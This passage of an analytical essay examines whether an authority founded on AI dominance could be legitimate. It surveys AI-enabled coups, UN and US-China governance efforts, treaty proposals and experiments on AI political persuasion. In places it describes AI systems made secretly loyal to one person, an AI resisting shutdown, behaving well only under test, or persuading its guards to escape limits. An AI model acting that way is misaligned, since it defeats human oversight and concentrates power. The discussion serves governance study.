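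Enforcers may serve a ruler they do not consider legitimate because they are well paid or afraid of what his opponents would do to them. A ruler can also recruit from a minority that would suffer if he fell, as Syria's Assad family did for decades. Paying guards is much cheaper than winning over a country. Hume's point therefore shows only that a ruler needs the loyalty of some people, and it gives him no reason to be fair to everyone else.

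Fear also gives people no reason to obey a new ruler until he controls the guards. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues were so afraid of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, that they arrested him within four months and later had him shot. An accepted rule of succession makes such struggles less likely. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 European monarchs who reigned between 1000 and 1800 and found that deposition was less common where the eldest son inherited. In most of these kingdoms, the rule depended on acceptance by the nobles. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice with the support of a small elite.

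### Wendt on recognition

In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt follows Hegel in arguing that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with a standing of their own, and will fight if refused. As weapons become more destructive, refusing recognition becomes more dangerous, even for great powers. Wendt thinks that over a long period this pushes states to recognise one another, then to defend one another, and finally to form a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force.

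Conquest could also unite the world, but Wendt thinks an empire could hold its subjects down only for a time, because they would keep struggling for equal standing. On his account, a world state is stable only if it recognises the equal standing of both individuals and peoples.

History gives Wendt some support. The European colonial empires had far better weapons than most of their subjects, and nearly all of them fell. France had largely beaten the rebel army in Algeria by 1960 and still left two years later. Yet slavery and serfdom survived for centuries in many places, even though enslaved people often rebelled. The wish for recognition explains why people resist, but their success depends on making domination too burdensome for the rulers to maintain. Algerians could do so because French voters and conscripts grew tired of the war.

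Wendt's mechanism therefore works only if subjects can hurt their ruler or he needs their cooperation. If a ruler could disarm everyone and needed nobody, people might hate his rule forever without being able to change it. They would have a grievance, as Wendt argues, but he would be wrong to expect it to bring the ruler down.

### A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation

"AI-Enabled Coups" (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group take power and keep it without many people's cooperation. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the state and citizens to keep working. Any of these can refuse, which has stopped some coups and discouraged others. That dependence would shrink if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

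Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could let someone seize power without depending on many people's cooperation. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who builds or tampers with AI systems could make them secretly loyal to him, so that they appear to serve a government or an army until he needs them. Or a few people in one company or government office could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The co-authors mainly discuss coups within one country, but depending less on other people would also matter for someone trying to rule other countries.

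AI weakens several practical reasons for a ruler to seek legitimacy. Robot police do not refuse orders to shoot, and software can search data for problems that officials would have hidden. If AI systems produce most of what the ruler wants, he also has less need for willing workers. The problem of succession is harder to remove, but a loyal AI system could protect the ruler's chosen heir. A ruler might then have no practical reason to be fair even to his guards.

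Governments funded by oil are an imperfect test of what happens when rulers depend less on their people. They can pay their soldiers from exports that employ few workers, so they have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth is associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, because individual countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Oil-funded rulers still need soldiers and engineers, so a ruler with capable AI could depend on people much less than they do.

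There are two serious doubts about the argument. First, controlling territory needs robots, factories, power stations and repair crews as well as software. People would go on running many of these after AI had surpassed them at office work, and during that period workers and soldiers could still refuse to cooperate. Second, an AI system that polices a country has to follow its ruler's intentions in situations nobody foresaw, and he may be unable to tell whether it will. Hume's problem of keeping the guards loyal would give way to a technical problem that belief in the ruler's right to rule could not solve.

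Even if a ruler's enforcement is overwhelming, legitimacy can still matter to him if he cares whether he is entitled to rule, or if other powers are strong enough to treat him differently depending on whether he is. His power guarantees neither condition. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want safeguards in place before anyone becomes that powerful. They want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the most capable ones. Employees, soldiers and officials have the most leverage to demand such safeguards while their employers still need their work.

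## Who now holds, or proposes to hold, international authority over AI

As of late November 2026, no global body licenses AI companies, inspects their models or penalises them for unsafe work. The European Union's binding AI rules cover only its own market. Elsewhere, national governments make the rules or choose not to. The United Nations studies AI and hosts debates about it. Some governments and researchers have proposed bodies with real power over AI.

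### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, co-chairs the panel. It published its first thematic brief in September 2026. The panel reports on the evidence, but no government or company has to act on its findings.

A second UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important earlier initiatives, and a hundred states had joined none.

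The Security Council could in principle order every state to regulate AI, much as it ordered them in 2001 to outlaw the financing of terrorism. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Bengio and the leaders of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The companies addressed a body on which 178 UN members have no seat. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

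France called for an international framework, and China for stronger regulation and more cross-border cooperation. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the UN should help governments share best practices and opposed "a global regulatory scheme". President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before. The United States can veto any binding rules on AI in the Security Council.

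### Proposals for an oversight agency

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which concerns the most capable AI systems. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the signatories asked UN members to explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

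The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21 countries behind the call to keep AI under human control, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counted 22. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain or France at the launch. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down research. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an agency inside the UN but is open to other arrangements, so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it.

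The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency. Its inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep the weapons they already had. An AI agency would mostly have to inspect the strongest states, because the leading developers are there, and it would have little to inspect unless the United States and China agreed.

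On 9 November President Macron of France brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The developers who signed promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models and build in ways to shut them down (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the French safety group CeSIA says the document lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

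By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Macron now argues that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would give the Call some means of enforcement, but it would also make a voluntary promise hard to refuse, as the threat of losing markets did in the Uruguay Round.

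At a summit in Barbados that day, Guterres also called on governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He has in mind compatible national systems, not a single set of world rules. The call is not binding and has no firm funding, and there is no sign that Washington or Beijing supports it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

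### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have preferred to deal with each other directly. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

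The channel is meant for accidents that could look like attacks. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power grid without orders, US officials would need a quick way to tell Beijing that no one had ordered it, and Beijing would need some reason to believe them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call.

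Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

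None of this gives the two governments formal authority over anyone else. But if they agreed on how to test models before release, the rest of the world would probably end up using models tested that way without having helped choose the tests.

### How far ahead the United States is

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot", but the measured lead in models is more modest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts it at about seven months, citing an estimate by the researcher Luke Emberson. If that lead still held in November 2026, the best Chinese models would be about as capable as the best American ones were in April. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in around six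 months if the United States stopped development alone. These estimates cannot account for systems that companies have built but kept private.

The American lead in chips is probably longer than the lead in models. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. More chips let a country train larger models and run more copies of them, so an advantage in chips could outlast one in models.

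A seven-month lead is far from AI dominance, because other countries can still resist. China makes its own rules for AI, has nuclear weapons and, according to analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, is ready to answer further American restrictions in kind. Close American allies signed the Finnish and Norwegian call although Washington opposes global regulation. China's models are useful for defence even though they trail America's. Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, his company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

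The American government does not directly hold the lead either. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, although states keep considerable power over those companies. Guterres fears that power is moving from governments to "a small number of companies and persons". A president who wanted to use the lead to rule other countries would first have to control the companies or get their cooperation.

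A small lead could become much larger if AI systems came to do most AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. If progress became ten times faster for whoever got there first, the leader would make almost six years of progress at the old pace in seven months. China would speed up too once it reached the same point, but the gap might already be decisive. Nobody knows whether progress would accelerate that much, and turning better software into control of other countries would also take factories, robots and time.

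### Who would decide, and who could leave

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want to prevent this race altogether. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much better than humans at every mental task) until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

The draft would ban training any model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

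An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or influence over AI might join later. Scher and colleagues would let a small number of states change the terms so that the agreement can respond quickly. This is sensible because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model trained at the computing limit two years from now would match one that takes nine times as much computing power today, so the limit would have to fall too.

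All countries would need to comply for the halt to work. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, use sanctions where that was not enough, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. A Kenyan company with twenty advanced chips could face inspections under rules that Kenya had no vote on. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course carries greater risks of extinction and concentrated power, their two main concerns.

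Finke's July 2026 paper is about how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it, and recommends that the limits stay in force for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for relaxing them. In the meantime, a state could withdraw by disclosing extraordinary events that justified leaving and giving four months' notice.

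Finke bases the notice period on how fast a rival could catch up. He imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the centre opened. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty. Of 86 treaties that earlier researchers studied, about 28 per cent had shorter ones.

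Every signatory would have the same right to leave, but some would benefit from it far more than others. The United States could demand better terms by threatening to leave and race ahead, while Canada would gain little by leaving. Finke also assumes that signatories cannot physically stop one another from cheating, so the main penalty would be damage to a state's reputation. Other researchers have suggested giving signatories keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could halt the rest. States without a key would still depend on those that had one.

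In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by expanding quickly and keeping chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share its other benefits with countries that supported the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. He hoped that even its rivals would eventually find it better to accept this bargain than to compete. The democracies would decide the terms, and a country that left would presumably lose the benefits. Amodei runs a company that such a coalition would need, so he had a commercial as well as a political interest in it.

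By September 2026 he was asking for something much broader. He told the Security Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone" and urged governments to put aside their differences. He proposed agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A government could support all of these and still want democracies to stay ahead, so the speech does not show that he has given up the coalition. But China could join these agreements as an equal, whereas the coalition was designed to make China give way.

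### An equal say or a quick decision

Eva Erman, who holds that the standards for an institution's legitimacy depend on its function, applied her ideas to AI with the political theorist Markus Furendal in their 2022 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They criticise judging AI governance only by whether it prevents harm and produces benefits. They think it also matters how decisions are made, and that global AI governance is legitimate only if it meets at least a democratic minimum, which they conclude much of it does not. They also think that handing certain kinds of decision to AI systems would make governance less legitimate, which matters for any agency that might use AI to enforce its rules.

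A treaty that the United States and China wrote for everyone would deny most people the equal say that Erman requires for laws, even if it made the world safer. So would rules that companies and a group of invited governments wrote for everyone else. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly complained at the November summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wants her country to buy AI systems only if it can switch them off. That would give Barbados some control over the systems it uses, but none over a model that someone elsewhere uses to attack its banks.

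The opposing argument is that only a small body led by the strongest states can act in time. Most of the leading developers are in two states, so restraint by those two matters most. A large body may also be too slow. Even the Montreal Protocol's tighter limits normally take six months to come into effect, while a company can build a data centre in four. Under a WTO-style consensus rule, a single government hoping to profit from AI could block a lower limit for years.

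Chesterman adds a historical reason to doubt that governments will create a more inclusive body soon. The League of Nations, the UN and the IAEA all followed wars or the use of nuclear weapons, and when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they had little appetite for anything ambitious and even less money for it. But he also cites the Montreal Protocol, which states adopted two years after agreeing on a framework treaty, as proof that they can sometimes act quickly.

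The need for speed is a good reason to let a few officials change a limit. It is a weaker reason to let two governments decide what the limits are for, how long they last and who sits on the council. All the states could settle those questions once, then leave urgent decisions to a small body that they could overrule or replace. Negotiating such a mandate might take longer than the seven months that separate the leading countries. But the strongest two have not moved fast either. Their main results so far are a promised hotline, a dialogue and an unwritten agreement on military AI.

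## Whether an authority founded on AI dominance could meet the standards

A country with a long lead in AI could use it to bargain for a treaty, to set the terms of a club, or to rule alone. Each choice would create an authority able to make a company in Kenya shut down its data centre, but the three would not have equally good claims to be obeyed.

### Three possible authorities

Suppose that about 150 states set up an AI agency by treaty, referred to here as the treaty body. Nobody threatens them, and any of them can leave on a year's notice. The agency limits the training of dangerous models, changes those limits by a two-thirds vote, and inspects data centres.

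The club consists of about ten states that make most of the world's advanced chips and AI models. They alone write the rules, and other countries must accept those rules to buy the chips or use the models. The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024 would have worked much like this.

The dominant ruler is one state, or a state-backed company, with AI dominance. It orders every other country to stop developing advanced AI and to follow any further rules it makes. Its AI systems can disable the computers, power stations and weapons of anyone who refuses.

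*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect a dominant ruler think one would emerge. The leader in AI would widen its lead by automating AI research, then use AI to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks and missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It could then stop all other AI programmes by threats or by force.

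Some of these people would rather the leader offered its rivals a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer to share AI's peaceful benefits with China and not interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for China accepting limits on its AI. This would look like a club, but China would be agreeing because it had already lost, and a club becomes more like a dominant ruler as its lead grows.

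### How they compare

| Standard | Treaty body | Club | Dominant ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State consent | Meets it for its members | Doubtful, because refusing costs so much | Fails |
| Democracy | Partly meets it, through elected governments | Fails for people outside the club | Fails |
| Results | Meets it if the leading AI states join | May meet it for safety rules | May meet it for a few safety rules |
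| Control by those ruled | Can meet it, with courts and a right to leave | Fails unless outsiders can challenge the rules | Fails |
| Mixed standard | Can meet it | Weak claim, stronger if the club is open to scrutiny | Fails unless the no-alternative exception applies |

The treaty body does best, but it could still fall short. If the United States or China stayed out, the agency would control everyone except the developers most likely to cause a disaster, so its results would do little to justify its authority. Many of its members would also be dictatorships, whose citizens would have no say through their governments. An agency that inspects private computers has a great deal of power, so on Scherz's graded standard individuals should have a right to take part in its decisions.

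The club's claim to legitimacy depends partly on what it threatens. If it declines to sell advanced chips to a country that has never had them, that country loses nothing it relied on. But a country that already runs its hospitals on the club's models could lose something it depends on, just as developing countries in the Uruguay Round stood to lose markets they already had. Each of the club's rules also needs to be assessed separately. On Raz's account, the club could have authority over Kenyans when it bans using AI to design viruses, because they have their own reasons to want that ban, but it would have none when it reserved the best chips for its members' companies.

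Even if the dominant ruler were a democracy, it would not answer to most of the people it ruled. Americans could vote out a president who ran the world, but they are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. A treaty accepting the ruler's authority would not help, because a state that signs under threat of force has not validly consented. Even if the ruler treated everyone kindly, they would still depend on its kindness, and Pettit objects to that dependence.

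A company would have a further problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes how social media companies wrote law-like rules and set up appeals when people questioned their power over public speech. Meta also created an Oversight Board that publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks these procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why it should have the power in the first place. He is writing about sociological legitimacy, but the point applies equally to the right to rule. If a company gave the Kenyan firm a fair hearing before closing its data centre, the firm could still ask who had made the company its judge. A government's backing would not answer this, because the government has no authority over Kenya to pass on.

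### The case for a ruler who prevents catastrophe

Defenders of a dominant ruler can accept all this and still argue that the treaty body would come too late. Suppose within a year several laboratories will be able to build an uncontrollable AI system that might kill everyone, and only one state can stop them all.

People everywhere would then have an overwhelming reason to want the laboratories stopped, and the best way to act on it would be to obey the state that could stop them. The laboratories' own governments would have no right to refuse, since no state may expose the rest of the world to a serious risk of death. Lefkowitz and Pettit both accept limits of this kind on what a state may decide for itself. Even the objection about domination is somewhat weaker, because people are also at the mercy of every laboratory that could kill them. Buchanan and Keohane allow an institution to fall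 short of their criteria when there is no feasible alternative and life without it would be bad enough.

This is a strong argument for stopping the laboratories, but it does not justify much more. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel, and the others should let her steer to the side of the road, but she does not gain the right to choose where they all go next. Likewise, a state that stopped a deadly project could expect others not to interfere, but it would have no right to set their taxes or decide who may own a computer.

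The argument also leaves out the danger of getting to that position. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a race by the United States for control of AI with an internationally agreed halt. They rate the race as high-risk for losing control of AI, for war and for a permanent harmful order, such as a stable world dictatorship. They rate it as low-risk only for misuse, since fewer people would have the technology. They rate the halt as low-risk for everything except a permanent harmful order, for which they rate it as medium-risk. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers whose institute favours a halt, but they suggest that a dominant ruler could be one of the catastrophes to avoid.

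The case for rule by the winner of an AI race depends on when it is judged, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose unregulated AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a treaty would cut that to 8 per cent. A race for dominance has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, and if the race avoids one, the winner's rule carries a further 2 per cent risk. Before the race, the treaty is the better choice, because the total risk of racing is 16.7 per cent. Once somebody has won, only the 2 per cent risk remains, and continued rule looks better than a treaty with an 8 per cent risk. The ruler's case is therefore strongest after it has exposed everyone to the danger of the race. If people accepted that case, every competitor would have a reason to race now and claim later that its rule was necessary.

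A dominant ruler would also struggle to keep claiming that there was no alternative. A treaty body might be impossible today because nobody could enforce its rules against the strongest states, but a ruler able to shut down every dangerous laboratory could enforce rules written by an assembly of states. The ruler might reply that an assembly would leak dangerous research, or vote to relax the ban for the sake of economic growth. Those risks are real, but the assembly could reduce them by keeping the research secret and requiring a larger majority to relax a limit than to tighten one. A ruler acting alone would face the same temptation to relax the ban, with nobody to stop it.

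Buchanan and Keohane's exception also requires a will to correct the fault, so the ruler could rely on it only while actually building its own replacement.

### Promises from a ruler nobody can punish

A dominant ruler might try to earn a right to rule by limiting its own power. It could, for example, promise to hand over power to an assembly of states in five years, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

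Suppose a ruler has promised to give up power on a certain day, and when that day comes, staying is worth 100 to it and leaving is worth 30. If others can impose a penalty of 80 for staying, it will leave, because staying is then worth only 20. If they can impose no penalty, it will leave only if it values keeping its word at more than 70. Its subjects cannot see how much it values keeping its word, and a ruler who plans to break the promise will say the same things as one who plans to keep it.

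Rost uses the Roman dictatorship as the classic example of a ruler who accepts limits. In an emergency, Rome could give one man full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC and resigned sixteen days later, once the crisis was over. Rost attributes his resignation to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, the expectations of his community, and the consequences he would have faced for staying. The arrangement later failed. Sulla took the office in 82 BC with an army behind him and no time limit, though he gave it up within about three years. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

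Rulers have sometimes gained by accepting limits on their power. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English Crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament had become strong enough to make it repay its debts. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. But the king accepted limits because he needed lenders, and a ruler with AI dominance might not need anyone's money. It could also afford to stay in control, since cheap enforcement would spare it the expense that has driven many occupiers out.

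Independent courts would not solve the problem by themselves, because a court cannot constrain a ruler that obeys it only by choice. Kadi won his case because the European institutions he sued could not simply ignore the judges. A court under a dominant ruler would need some power of its own.

AI might make such a court possible. Engineers could build the ruler's systems to refuse any order the court declared unlawful, or give several countries keys to the hardware so that any of them could shut it down. Either measure would be much better than a promise, because it would still work if the ruler changed its mind. But outsiders would have to check that the ruler had no hidden, unrestricted copy and could not build one, and the ruler would know its systems better than they did. They would have a better chance if they helped design the systems before anyone became dominant.

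The most convincing thing a dominant ruler could do is give others enough power to resist it. Suppose it controls 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and needs at least 60 per cent to overpower everyone else. If it hands over ten percentage points a year, its share will fall to 60 per cent after three years and 50 per cent after four. Everyone else depends on its goodwill until its share drops below 60 per cent, after which they can enforce the rest of the timetable. Transferring 35 points in the first month would give them that power much sooner. In practice, nobody would know the exact threshold, and the ruler might have undeclared chips.

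An early transfer creates another problem, because a ruler that has given up enough power to make its promise believable can no longer stop a dangerous project alone. If it shares the chips among rival states, it may restart the race it used to justify its rule. It would therefore have to hand them to a joint body that already existed.

The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that a UN agency take control of dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Weaker states could not catch up with a dominant ruler in this way, so they would have even more reason to insist that it give up its advantage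 first.

If the transfer succeeded, the joint body would have the right to rule. The former ruler, now one of its members, could claim at most to have been a precursor of the kind Nagel describes. Someone who refused to obey that ruler before the transfer would not have been wrong merely because the transfer later succeeded.

### Ratification by people whom the ruler can persuade

The ruler might hold a referendum instead of handing over power, and claim that its subjects had accepted its rule. Recent experiments on AI persuasion give reason to distrust such a result.

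Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to give facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. In the study with a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

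Similar conversations can affect how people feel about candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported her. That is about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in the previous two elections. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

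AI now persuades people better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the two over 18,978 conversations. The experts included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

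The AI seems to have won by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to reply at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. People could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, it raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who disagreed at the start, while signing rose mainly among those who already agreed. A ruler could therefore use one approach to win over opponents and another to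 get supporters to vote.

These effects mostly wear off. Five to ten months after the experiment that tested AI against debaters, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently loyal, but it could decide a vote held the next day, and a ruler could repeat it before every vote. Nobody has tested what years of daily conversation with such a system would do. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which cheap persuasion lets an elite choose public opinion instead of being limited by it. This prediction rests on assumptions about costs and is not evidence that any government can do it.

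In the experiments that pitted AI against debaters and other humans, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human. As a rough calculation, suppose 60 per cent of voters in a referendum oppose the dominant ruler, and every one of them has such a conversation just before the vote. At the AI rate, support would rise from 40 to about 69 per cent. This is almost certainly too high, because people would hold stronger views about a foreign ruler than about a policy, and some people in the experiments might have changed their minds anyway. But human persuaders would also produce a majority, of between 54 and 60 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the other side can talk to voters too.

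Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from its persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, which nearly all participants already knew. It moved by 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, from two studies with 3,208 people, that a general warning about AI persuasion also gives some protection.

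Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result resembles Williams's test of whether people still accept something once they understand how someone got them to accept it. About half of the shift disappeared when people understood what the chatbot was doing. The other half might be a reasonable response to good evidence. But people who saw the chatbot's instructions may also have discounted some true facts, so the experiment does not separate good persuasion from bad.

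A referendum could still be good evidence if the ruler disclosed what its systems were trying to do, let opponents use equally capable ones, and held further votes at least a year apart. But if the ruler built everyone's AI models, it could decide what arguments they made, even for its opponents. Voters would also need to know that the ruler would leave if it lost. To meet these conditions, the ruler would have to give up a good deal of control before the vote, so a referendum cannot replace the transfer of power.

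### When the ruler is an AI

Unlike a human ruler who uses AI, an AI that ruled by itself might not give reasons that people understand, and it might never die. People could come under the rule of such an AI by accident if a would-be dominant ruler lost control of its system. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect a country to dominate the world through superintelligence assume the country can control the AI, while those who expect human extinction think it cannot.

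People could also appoint an AI deliberately. Rost considers a favourable version, in which a single AI far more capable than any human institution gets a limited job, such as checking that states keep a treaty, and tries to do it properly. Human institutions can overrule or replace the AI and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that oversight breaks down when they do not. Rost tests the arrangement against six conditions and concludes that it fails four of them for structural reasons.

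Rost follows Rawls, who held that a government must justify its power with reasons its citizens can assess. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. The developer could have solved that problem by publishing them, but nobody could solve it for an AI whose reasoning no human could follow. Raz's account avoids this problem because it lets people judge a ruler by its record. Rost replies that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. This is a serious problem if the AI's job is to distribute water fairly, but much less serious if it counts chips in data centres and inspectors can recount them.

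Rost compares the AI's accountability with that of a central bank. A central bank can keep its reasoning fairly private and still answer to a parliament that can question and replace its governors. These checks would all weaken together with the AI, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's work. But legislators already rely on economists who know more than they do, and overseers could rely on other AI systems. That would help only if the other systems came from independent builders who had something to gain from finding faults. Rost thinks technical progress might solve the accountability problem.

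The same may be true of corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. An AI that could prevent its own shutdown would have to want to accept it, or its builders would need restraints that it could not escape. Rost thinks it might also decide that keeping people's trust was useful. People under a human ruler have to rely on his motives too. Engineers can test thousands of copies of an AI in different situations, which is impossible with a human ruler, but a capable system might behave well only when it recognised a test.

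On domination, Rost argues that such a large gap in ability by itself gives the AI uncontrolled power over people. But ability does not guarantee power, since a brilliant adviser with no means of acting on his advice dominates nobody. Rost's conclusion follows only if superior ability lets an AI get around its limits, for instance by persuading the people who guard it. The experiments with debaters give this some support. But the AI's advantage in them disappeared when researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, so limits on how an AI communicates can reduce its power without reducing its ability.

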